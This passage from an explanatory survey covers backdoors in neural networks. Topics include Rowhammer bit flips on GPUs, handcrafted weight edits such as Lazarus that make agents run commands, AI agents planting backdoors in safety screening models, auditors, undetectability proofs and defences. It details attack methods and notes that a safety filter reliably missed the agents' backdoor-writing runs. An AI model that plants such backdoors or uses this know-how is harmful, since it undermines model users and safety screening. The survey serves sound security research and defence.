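| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |
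| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |

With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block, which is more than error correction can repair. On an A6000 with error correction turned on, the attack caused an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the card until someone reset it. Some errors also let the attacker take control of the whole computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* attributes this result to four cards, but the researchers could turn on error correction only on the A6000, because they rented the other three from cloud providers that don't offer the option.

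NVIDIA issued new guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), a research-computing network, passed it on to its members and advised them not to rely on error correction alone. NVIDIA also recommends restricting which parts of the computer's memory a graphics card can reach, using data-centre products where security matters most, and reviewing who shares each card. Newer graphics memory may be safer. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* reports that cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 seemed to resist the attacks that preceded GPUThor.

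GeForge, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GPUThor tried to take control of the computer and did not target the weights. Still, GPUThor's counts amount to between 0.3 and 1.4 weak cells per 4,096 bytes. The higher figure is within the range that Tol and colleagues found in ordinary memory, so a shortage of weak cells no longer rules out a backdoor on a card without error correction. An attacker who has taken over the computer can overwrite the weights without looking for suitable cells.

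### BridgeHammer: one memory for both processors

Many laptops and small devices have a GPU on the same chip as the CPU, and the two share memory. An attacker can hammer this shared memory from the CPU to change the weights that the GPU uses. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) demonstrated this on an Intel Core i7-8700.

The backdoor comes from ROBBIN, and the new difficulty is timing. The CPU loads the weights, prepares the network for the GPU and then passes the weights' memory location to the GPU. The attacker has to move the chosen pages onto weak memory before that last step, and flip the bits after it but before the first query. Wang and colleagues tracked the victim program's progress by measuring small differences in memory access time, and paused it twice, once to move the pages and once to flip the bits.

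| Network | Weights | Pages hammered | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy before and after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 18 | 70 | 90.5%, 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 130 | 319 | 92.0%, 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 342 | 1,513 | 90.9%, 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 52 | 359 | 91.3%, 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 78 | 496 | 93.3%, 85.9% | 90.2% |
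| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 250 | 1,701 | 96.1%, 85.1% | 88.7% |

Across the six configurations, all on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 88.9% of images on average. Clean accuracy averaged 86.3%, about six points below the unaltered networks' 92.4%, and the largest drop was 11 points. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the trigger works without any flips, which would be useful to know after the ROBBIN results.

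The power to pause the victim program is a strong assumption. Linux normally lets a program pause only programs that belong to the same user, and an attacker with that much access might be able to replace the model file instead. A checksum of the weights computed just before the first query also detected the changes, although it would miss later flips.

### What an attacker needs in practice

In a Rowhammer attack on a network's weights, the attacker runs a program on the same machine, using the same memory chips. Cloud customers often share machines, and a malicious app can share a phone or laptop with a network. On graphics cards, GPUHammer can work if customers take turns on a card and leave their data in its memory. It can't reach other customers' data if the provider gives each customer a whole card or uses NVIDIA's partitioning feature, which assigns them separate parts of the memory.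 A company that runs only a single model on its own servers doesn't share their memory with strangers' programs.

The attacker must also have tested that particular memory beforehand. Tol and colleagues took 94 minutes to test 128 MB. At that rate, an 8 GB module would take about four days. They also found that testing a very large region at once made the computer unresponsive. The results are useless on any other machine, and cloud customers can rarely choose which machine they get. Roy and colleagues therefore assume a fixed platform where the same service runs for a long time. That is plausible for a device in a shop or factory, but less so for a cloud service that moves between servers.

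The backdoor attacks also need white-box access, which is easiest to get when the network is public. Yao and colleagues add that attackers could steal private weights by measuring power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, but that would be a separate attack with its own requirements.

Influencing where the weights are placed in memory may be the hardest condition to meet outside a laboratory. In DeepHammer, Don't Knock and BridgeHammer, the attacker's program can read the victim's weight file, and one operating system manages the memory of both. The attacker exploits the fact that this system tends to reuse memory that a program has just released. Tol and colleagues point out that Rowhammer can cross from one virtual machine to another. However, this way of placing the weights would not work between customers in separate virtual machines, because they normally have separate operating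 systems and files. GPUHammer similarly relies on a popular memory manager that immediately reuses released memory, and the paper did not test the attack with NVIDIA's standard memory manager.

The CPU experiments all used desktop computers with Intel processors. Servers usually have error-correcting main memory, which makes the attack harder, though other researchers have bypassed it.

These conditions are most likely to occur together on a shared workstation, a university computer or a small device that runs a downloaded network for weeks at a time alongside other people's programs. They are least likely at a company that keeps its weights private and runs them on dedicated machines, as developers of large commercial models generally do.

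## Backdoors written directly into a model's weights

Someone who can edit a model file before other people download it can set any weight to any value, without needing weak memory cells or a program on the victim's machine. The Purdue group used such access to retrain a published network, but later attackers skipped the retraining and wrote the backdoor directly into the weights. In 2026, AI agents began writing these backdoors too.

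### A second network beside the first

*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that adds a second network to detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues had ruled this out because users normally specify the model's structure. The attacker has no training data and leaves every original weight unchanged, but can add neurons and connections.

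The added network, TrojanNet, has four layers of eight neurons and sees only a 4 × 4 patch of the image. Its triggers are patterns of five dark and eleven bright pixels, of which there are 4,368. Tang and colleagues trained it to recognise these patterns and to output zeros for everything else, including random pieces of ordinary photographs. This training doesn't involve the target network, so the same module fits many networks. A final step blends the two outputs:

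y = α · y_trojan + (1 − α) · y_original, with α between 0.5 and 1

Suppose α is 0.7 and the original network assigns a sign a probability of 0.8 for "stop" and 0.2 for "speed limit". Without a trigger, TrojanNet outputs zeros, so the blended values are 0.24 and 0.06 and the answer is still "stop". With the trigger for "speed limit", TrojanNet outputs 1 for that label, so the values become 0.24 and 0.76 and the answer changes to "speed limit". A softmax then turns the blended values back into probabilities.

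Tang and colleagues report that their attack succeeded 100% of the time with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs, even with a separate trigger for every class, and that existing detectors missed it. But anyone who compares the model's structure with the expected one will see the extra branch.

### Existing neurons as the detector

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong and colleagues kept the network's structure and changed only its weights. They observed that many neurons in a clean network respond to arbitrary patterns but barely affect its outputs. The attacker looks for neurons that can be switched off without lowering accuracy, then chooses those whose activations differ most between images with and without the trigger.

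Suppose the toy road-sign classifier had a fourth hidden neuron that doesn't affect either score:

h4 = max(0, 0.5·w + 0.2·c)

If the whiteness w of ordinary signs lies between 0 and 0.8 and their corner is dark, h4 is between 0 and 0.4. A bright sticker on the corner moves this range to between 0.2 and 0.6. The two ranges overlap, so h4 is a poor detector. The attacker makes three changes:

1. Raising the weight on c from 0.2 to 1 moves the range for stickered signs to between 1.0 and 1.4, well clear of the ordinary one.
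2. Adding a bias of −0.4 makes h4 zero for every ordinary sign and leaves 0.6 to 1.0 for stickered signs.
3. Raising the weight from h4 to the speed-limit score from 0 to 4 adds between 2.4 and 4.0 to that score when the sticker is present. The stop score can never exceed 2, so the network always answers "speed limit".

The bias, which Hong and colleagues call a guard bias, also protects the backdoor from retraining. As in the BadNets example, training changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, and that activation is now zero on clean images. In convolutional networks, Hong and colleagues also replace a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, which respond strongly when the pattern appears.

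On four image datasets, the attack succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered accuracy on clean images by up to about three percentage points. It required 50 to 250 sample images and took a few minutes for the simpler networks and an hour for a face-recognition network.

The evidence that these backdoors resist defences is mixed. Five rounds of retraining on clean images lowered the attack's success rate by up to about 11%, compared with 16% for backdoors planted by poisoning. Against a defence that removes filters that stay inactive on clean images, the handcrafted backdoors did better than poisoned ones on photographs of house numbers but worse on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse flagged at most 10% of the digit networks when the trigger was larger than 12 × 12 pixels, but a patch of that size covers almost a fifth of the image. Lowering the attack's success rate to 93% let an 8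 × 8 trigger escape detection completely.

### From edited facts to triggers in language models

Language models opened another route, because researchers had already developed ways to change single facts in them. Such methods treat part of the model as a store of associations. A layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W, and the edit adds a small correction:

W′ = W + u·vᵀ, so that W′h = Wh + (v·h)·u

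If v·h is about 1 when the text mentions a certain subject and close to 0 otherwise, the correction u affects the output only for that subject. In 2023, Mithril Security used such an edit to make the language model GPT-J-6B state a chosen falsehood, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main public model repository. The edited model still performed normally on standard tests.

BadEdit (2024) applied the idea to backdoors by treating the trigger as the subject and the attacker's output as the fact. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors written by AI agents, reports that BadEdit needs only a small set of poisoned examples to calculate the edit. However, such edits give less control over the exact wording as the desired output gets longer. This matters little for a label or a name, but a command with a wrong character won't run.

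### Lazarus: one neuron for each token of a command

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, solved this problem by giving each token of the command its own neuron. Their attack, Lazarus, comes from Microsoft and targets language models that work as agents. The attacker can change the model's weights but does not control the harness or the computer the agent runs on.

The number of edited neurons limits the length of the command but not the damage it can do, because a command of a few tokens can download and run a program of any length. That program has the agent's access to files and passwords.

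Lazarus uses dormant neurons, which can be silenced with almost no effect on the model's predictions. These neurons were plentiful. In two of the three models tested, silencing 128 neurons in the last feed-forward layer shifted next-token probabilities by an average of about 2% at most.

In these models, a neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and one set of output weights, d. Its activation is

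a(h) = silu(g·h) · (u·h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

and it adds a(h)·d to the numbers from which the model computes its next token. The basic version of the attack sets g and u equal, so a(h) becomes z² / (1 + e^(−z)) with z = g·h. If the trigger gives z = 8 and other text gives z = −8, the activation is 64.0 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The attacker points d towards the first token of the command. A second neuron reacts to the trigger followed by that first token and produces the second token, and so on to the end of the command. A short round of training, restricted to these neurons, then reduces side effects on ordinary text.

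| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

These figures are for triggers that the agent comes across while it works, such as the word "django" in a file. The command was harmless and printed a short text. On Gemma-4-31B, the third model, the attack reached 100% on the data used to choose its settings. That figure may be too high, because the attack on Qwen reached 98.2% on the same kind of data but 83.7% in the final test.

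Most of the results come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers supplied the correct beginning of the command and checked whether the model would predict each next token. This is easier than writing the command unaided. The researchers tested only Nemotron on writing freely, and it still produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions. It also produced the command in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger, an error that had not occurred in the recorded sessions.

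The attack was much less reliable when the attacker didn't know the harness. Each harness expects commands in its own format, so Zeng and colleagues edited 60 neurons in Qwen to cover 15 formats at once. The edited model wrote the complete command correctly in 75% of cases in one harness the edit covered, 26% in another, and 40% in a harness it didn't cover. Most failures in the second harness contained the right command with incorrect punctuation around it.

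Zeng and colleagues call the backdoor "invisible to benchmarks". Each edited version of Qwen solved 37 of 88 terminal tasks, while the original solved 41. With only one attempt per task, the test was too small to show whether this difference was chance or a real loss.

Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent, found the core idea in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months developing and testing it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that, as of November, Microsoft had not seen any attackers use the technique.

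### Agents that write the backdoor themselves

In 2026, researchers showed that language models can read and edit another network's weights when given only a goal in plain language. They called this weight-space programming and used it to improve models. Dabholkar and colleagues, at Purdue and Stony Brook universities, later used the same method to plant backdoors in five open vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

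Three of the targets screen images for harmful content, and the trigger was meant to make them answer "Safe". The other two answer questions about the text in an image, and the trigger was meant to make them answer "1337" to any question. The agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, also designed the triggers, which could change each pixel's brightness by at most four of 256 levels, a difference that is hard to see. The agents were not allowed to compute gradients or run a training loop.

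| Target | Agent | Weights changed | Cost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (screening) | Opus 5.5 | 0.003% | $22.52 | 93% to 98% |
| LlavaGuard (screening) | Mythos 5.2 | run stopped | $8.34 | none |
| QwenGuard (screening) | Opus 5.5 | 0.019% | $15.07 | at least 98% |
| QwenGuard (screening) | Mythos 5.2 | 0.023% | $18.95 | at least 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2 (screening) | Opus 5.5 | 0.015% | $9.80 | at least 98% |
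| ShieldGemma 2 (screening) | Mythos 5.2 | 0.0003% | $29.12 | at least 98% |
| PaliGemma (text reading) | Opus 5.5 | 0.014% | $10 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL (text reading) | Opus 5.5 | 0.003% | $21 | 78% to 100% |

The agents' safety filter stopped one of the eight runs, Mythos's run on LlavaGuard, after half an hour. The other seven finished, including two by Mythos on similar models, so the filter did not reliably stop these runs.

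Accuracy on clean images changed by no more than two percentage points. The 78% comes from scanned receipts, many of which are tall and narrow. On those, the trigger often produced a garbled version of "1337", but never left the correct answer intact. The percentages of changed weights are small because the models are large. The largest edit changed about 860,000 weights. An attacker can easily change that many in a file, but the bit-flip attacks attempted far fewer changes.

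In the two screening models that write out full answers, the agents built similar circuits. Edited filters at the image input detect the trigger, and normally quiet neurons carry the signal to the language part of the model. There, a single value is high when the trigger is present and low when it is not. In one run, it was about 10 for triggered images and at most 0.012 for clean ones. A high value makes a chain of neurons produce the attacker's answer token by token, much as in Lazarus.

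The two agents backdoored ShieldGemma, which only chooses between "yes" and "no", in different ways. Opus edited the final layer to favour the "safe" answer. Mythos edited the image input so that a triggered picture reached the rest of the model as a blank grey one, which the model correctly classified as safe.

Quantisation, which stores the edited weights in fewer bits, sometimes removed the backdoor but usually damaged the model as well. Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that it either preserves the backdoor or ruins the model. In their own results, however, the QwenGuard model edited by Opus lost its backdoor at 4 bits and still agreed with the original on 98% of clean inputs.

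These agents got feedback by running the screening models between 2,200 and 3,600 times, and they could submit versions for scoring. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested five language models without such feedback. The models received the target's weights and a description of the backdoor, but they had no task data and could not run the target. All five backdoored a small digit classifier, in one case by changing just six weights. Only GPT-6 Astra also backdoored an image classifier and a small language model that sorts news articles, and its success rate was 100% on all three targets.

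*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) describes a cheap language model that planted backdoors in three small language models. One run took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. The cheap model's narrow edits were less precise, though, and caused errors without the trigger in roughly 9% to 10% of cases on a wider range of text than they had targeted.

### Agents as auditors

Dabholkar and colleagues also used an agent to detect backdoors. It could read a model's weights but could not run the model or see the original. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. Signs it found included a few unusually large weights in otherwise smooth layers, and output weights that pointed towards particular words, such as "Safe".

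The result is based on very few models. The paper doesn't report how many the auditor examined, but its experiments produced seven backdoored models from five originals. If the auditor examined each model once, it could have detected all seven backdoors with a true detection rate as low as about 65%, and raised no false alarms on the five originals with a false-alarm rate as high as 45%. The backdoored models are also closely related, because the same two agents made all the edits under the same instructions.

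A much larger test had weaker results. Zeng and colleagues gave 114 models edited by Lazarus and 103 clean ones to two AI auditors, which could also run the models. The team also trained a simple statistical detector on some of these models and tested it on the rest. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence from a model's weights and outputs.

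| Study | Method | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabholkar and colleagues | AI agent | all (apparently 7) | none (apparently of 5) |
| Zeng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Statistical detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| Tanveer | Scanner | 4 of 5 | none of 17 |

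Opus wrongly classified 47 of the edited models as clean. Astra never did, but it reached no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models, so users could not rely on it to confirm that a model was safe. Tanveer's scanner had the same problem because it labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", the same label it gave the one backdoored model it failed to flag. The statistical detector did best, but it was trained on edits made by the same method to the same three models.

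Auditors may also need to run analysis programs. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was given two small add-on sets of weights and had to pick the backdoored one by reading the numbers alone. It was right in 13 of 32 trials at one setting and 17 of 32 at another, no better than guessing. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports success on fully retrained copies of a small model, but none on an add-on of this kind.

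None of these audits faced an attacker who was trying to evade them. Dabholkar and colleagues asked their agents only to preserve clean accuracy and make the trigger work. An attacker could also hide the edits from an inspector. In the handcrafted attack, Hong and colleagues kept their new filter weights within each layer's normal range, and a statistical analysis had difficulty telling the altered networks from unaltered ones. Zeng and colleagues prove that Lazarus must leave large weights behind under certain conditions, including the use of one neuron per token. Their bound weakens if the attacker spreads the command over more neurons, but they did not test whether this makes the edits harder to find.

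Hong and colleagues argue that no defence can stop every such backdoor, because an attacker who knows the defence can work around it. They compare the task to finding an unknown malicious function in a compiled program.

Comparing a model with its original is a more reliable way to find a backdoor than inspecting the model alone. Ordinary retraining changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. Pogorelec reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told users that reliable detection requires this comparison. The comparison doesn't help if an insider edited the model before its first release, because the supposed original then contains the backdoor too. A digital signature has the same limit, since it can show that a file has not changed since it was signed but not that it was clean beforehand.

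## Backdoors that provably cannot be detected

Hong and colleagues argued that an attacker can work around any known defence, but they had no proof. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every practical test, including tests not yet invented. Their proofs rest on the same kind of assumption as modern encryption, and the strongest result covers only an unusual type of network.

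In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier, then secretly sells advice on how to alter the last digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan.

### What "undetectable" means

F is again a network from honest training and G the attacker's version, which now comes with a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that G labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

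|Pr[A(G) = 1] − Pr[A(F) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

where the output 1 means "backdoored". The left side is the test's advantage. A test that flags 60% of backdoored networks and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. A negligible amount shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such fraction. A tester with unlimited time could still succeed by trying every possible key.

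Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor must leave clean accuracy practically unchanged.

The definition has two versions. Under black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while under the stronger version, white-box undetectability, the tester also sees all the weights. Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe the tester's access, not the attacker's as they did earlier.

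### A signature hidden in the input

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a backdoor that needs no cryptography. The attacker divides the input numbers into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one per group. Each bit sets whether the count of non-negative numbers in its group must be odd or even, and the altered network checks that every group matches. An input chosen without knowing the secret triggers the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ, while the attacker can make any input trigger it by changing at most one sign per group. But the network contains the secret, so anyone who finds it can use the backdoor too.

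A digital signature solves this problem. The holder of a private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Producing a valid signature from the public key alone is infeasible. The attacker builds only the public key into the network, which reads its input as a message w, one bit y and a string of bits σ:

G(w, y, σ) = the answer that y selects, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)  
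G(w, y, σ) = F(w, y, σ) otherwise

A colour photograph of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels contains three million brightness values, each with 256 possible levels. An attacker could hide the bit y and a 512-bit signature in the lowest bits of 513 of these values, changing each by at most one level.

The proof is a reduction, which turns a method for solving one problem into a method for solving another. Suppose someone without the private key had an efficient way to find an input on which G and F differ. They differ only where the signature check succeeds, so that input must contain a valid signature. A forger who has only the public key could then build G with that key, run the method and copy the signature from the input it finds. If forging signatures is infeasible, a tester who only submits inputs therefore cannot feasibly find one on which G and F differ.

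This works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Secure signatures can be built from any such function.

The signature also keeps other people from copying the trigger. Anyone who sees a yellow sticker fool the BadNets classifier can put the same sticker on another sign. A signature is valid for only one message, and collecting many signatures doesn't help anyone sign a new message.

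Goldwasser and colleagues add that most natural versions of this backdoor survive retraining. The part of the network that checks signatures gives the same output on every input without a valid signature, so ordinary training examples don't change its weights.

However, the theorem does not guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who reads the weights. That person still can't find a triggering input, but may recognise the checking circuit and reject the network.

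### Random weights with a hidden pattern

The second construction is white-box undetectable. It applies to random Fourier features, a method from 2007 that uses a single hidden layer with random weights. The network computes

score(x) = Σ v_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

and the sign of the score is its answer. An honest trainer draws every number in the lists g_i from a normal distribution and each b_i at random between 0 and 1. Training then sets only the output weights v_i.

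The attacker picks a secret list of numbers s and draws each g_i so that g_i · s lies extremely close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −2.5. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input. This shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some whole turns, and so reverses its sign:

cos(2π(g_i · (x + s) + b_i)) ≈ −cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

Take s = (3, 4), g = (0.3, −0.1), x = (0.2, 0.1) and b = 0, so g · s = 0.5. Before s is added to x, g · x = 0.05 and the cosine is 0.95. Afterwards, g · (x + s) = 0.55 and the cosine is −0.95. The cosine changes sign in every neuron, so the whole score changes sign and the network gives the opposite answer.

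As points in space, the lists g_i lie in thin parallel layers, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". A plot would reveal the layers in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the points look like ordinary random noise to anyone who doesn't know the direction of s.

That claim rests on an assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two problems is infeasible even for quantum computers: estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector, and finding a set of independent vectors that are nearly as short as possible. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same family of problems. If a test could recognise the backdoored networks, anyone could tell layered points from normal ones by training a network on the points and running the test on it, which would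 contradict the assumption.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, and the tester can inspect both the training data and the weights. A customer could therefore demand proof that the company ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored network. To prevent this, the customer would also have to control the source of randomness.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which random data vary more than in other directions.

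Both constructions need a layer of random weights that training never changes, while ordinary training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The trigger in the Fourier version is also easy to copy, because anyone who has an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s.

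Making the trigger smaller also makes the backdoor less secure. For a network with a million inputs, a trigger that changes about 1,000 of them relies on the difficulty of a lattice problem in about 1,000 dimensions, while one that changes only 100 relies on a much easier problem in 100 dimensions.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness of the lattice version in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides, so the backdoor gives the attacker little advantage even though it is undetectable.

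### Why robustness becomes hard to certify

A network is robust to adversarial examples if small changes to an input never change its answer. Suppose a training procedure always produced robust networks, and an attacker had an undetectable backdoor for it. Every input to the backdoored network G would then have an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could tell G from the robust network F. Any efficient test that rejected every vulnerable network would therefore also reject nearly all of the robust networks the procedure produced.

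The signature construction proves this for any training procedure when inspectors can only submit inputs. When inspectors can read the weights, the conclusion holds only for procedures that have a white-box backdoor. If a procedure also supplied a proof of robustness that customers could check, the check would expose G, so that procedure could have no undetectable backdoor.

### Extensions to deeper networks

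Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and others for planting undetectable backdoors in some deep networks and language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use, and even the networks without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits in this construction.

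The closest result to ordinary practice comes from Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Their attacker starts with a finished image classifier and changes some of the weights in its last layers. For a neuron with the list of input weights w, the new list is

w + η + ξ · s

where η is random noise, s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries and ξ is a random number. The trigger pushes the network's internal representation of the image along s. Choudhary and colleagues prove that telling these weights from w + η, the same network with only the noise, is as hard as sparse PCA.

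The theorem therefore compares the backdoored network with a noisy copy, not with the original. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise leaves nearly all answers unchanged, so a sound detector has to accept the noisy copy. But a cautious user could reject both, since publishers have no obvious reason to add such noise. Anyone with the original weights would also see that the network had changed.

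The theorem also guarantees only that a tester's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, and it gives no rate. This mattered in the experiments on CIFAR-10, where the noisy ResNet-18 classified 86.8% of clean images correctly and the backdoored one 78.3%, so a tester who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell them apart. The attack on a vision transformer was much better hidden, lowering clean accuracy only from 97.5% to 97.3% while succeeding on 99.6% of triggered images. Across all nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing scanners had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

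Bogdanov and colleagues prove that some backdoors are undetectable even to testers with unlimited computing power. The network can be deep, but its first layer must be random, fixed and much narrower than the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The attacker picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws the first layer so that it maps z almost to zero. As a result, the inputs x and x + z produce nearly the same output.

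For example, a neuron with the weights 0.5, 1.2 and −0.7 maps z = (1, −1, −1) to 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0. Anyone can find this z by trying all eight combinations of signs, but finding a comparable z for a neuron with thousands of weights is infeasible under a lattice assumption.

This backdoor makes the network treat different inputs alike, but doesn't let the attacker choose a label. Its trainer could also use z to prove who made the network. "Undetectable" is also a looser term here. With 10,000 inputs and 100 first-layer neurons, the bound on a tester's advantage is around 0.1, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

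Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape detection under stated conditions, though they also wrote that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". None of these white-box theorems covers a network in which ordinary training set every weight and the tester compares it with other networks of that kind. They also don't apply to backdoors made by the usual poisoning, bit flips or weight edits. The theorems therefore don't show that inspecting ordinary trained networks is hopeless, although people often infer this from them. The statistical detector that caught most of the models edited by Lazarus shows that inspection can work against a particular attack.

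### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of failing, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare, even if the program always gives the wrong result when asked to add x and y directly.

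The same approach works for a network that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to linear. The user picks two random points on a line through the input, runs the network on both and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs back to the input. If the outputs are 7 at a distance of 2 from the input and 11 at a distance of 4, the estimate for the input is 3, regardless of what the network outputs there. The user repeats this and takes the median estimate. Each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input, so it rarely lands where the backdoor has an effect.

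This method loses precision. In the basic version, if the network takes 1,000 input numbers, a user who wants an error of at most δ needs the network's own error to be at most δ/20,000 on most inputs. The proofs also cover relationships close to polynomials and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, but not tasks such as recognising faces, where nobody knows a simple formula for the right answer.

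The 2022 paper proposed a simpler remedy, averaging the network's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. This works only if the noise is larger than the trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* explains that an attacker can also corrupt the network's answers on all inputs near a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A defender might not need to inspect a network in advance if they can recognise a triggered input during use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks an honest function f from some class of functions. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker picks a second function from the class that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or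 the second function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of being right is

1 − (a constant) · VC · ε, or 1/2 if that is larger

VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender errs roughly once in a thousand games. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, then takes a vote among the learned functions on the input in question. Most samples contain no backdoored inputs, so the vote usually gives the answer the function would give without the backdoor.

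Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can defend any class of functions that is efficient to learn, but that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, it cannot defend the class of all reasonably small circuits. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence is easier than learning. The defender only has to count the questions on the path to the answer. About one input in a million reaches a given answer 20 questions deep, so an unusually long path is suspicious.

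These guarantees depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Real attackers choose their own triggers, but if attackers in the game could do the same, they could plant an undetectable backdoor too easily for the game to be useful.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples can't plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. The training procedure learns the rule that separates triggered inputs from others, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure.

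Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. One secret rule checked whether the number at a particular position in a list of 16 numbers was at least 512. The attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were right 85% to 93% of the time. When the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers instead, both sides did no better than guessing.

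The defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get before an attack. The theorem is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, and does not show that a defender can detect the backdoor without such examples.

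## Finding and removing backdoors

Since 2018, researchers have been building detectors for backdoors that attackers plant by ordinary poisoning or weight editing. The theorems on undetectable backdoors do not cover these. A company that trains its own network can search the training data for poisoned examples. Someone who downloads a trained network usually has only the weights and some clean test images, and so has to test the network itself or screen its inputs.

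### Sorting the training data by its activations

Finding a trigger in raw examples is hard if nobody knows what it looks like. Two filtering methods from 2018 therefore first train a network on the suspect data, so that it learns the backdoor, and then use its activations to identify the poisoned examples.

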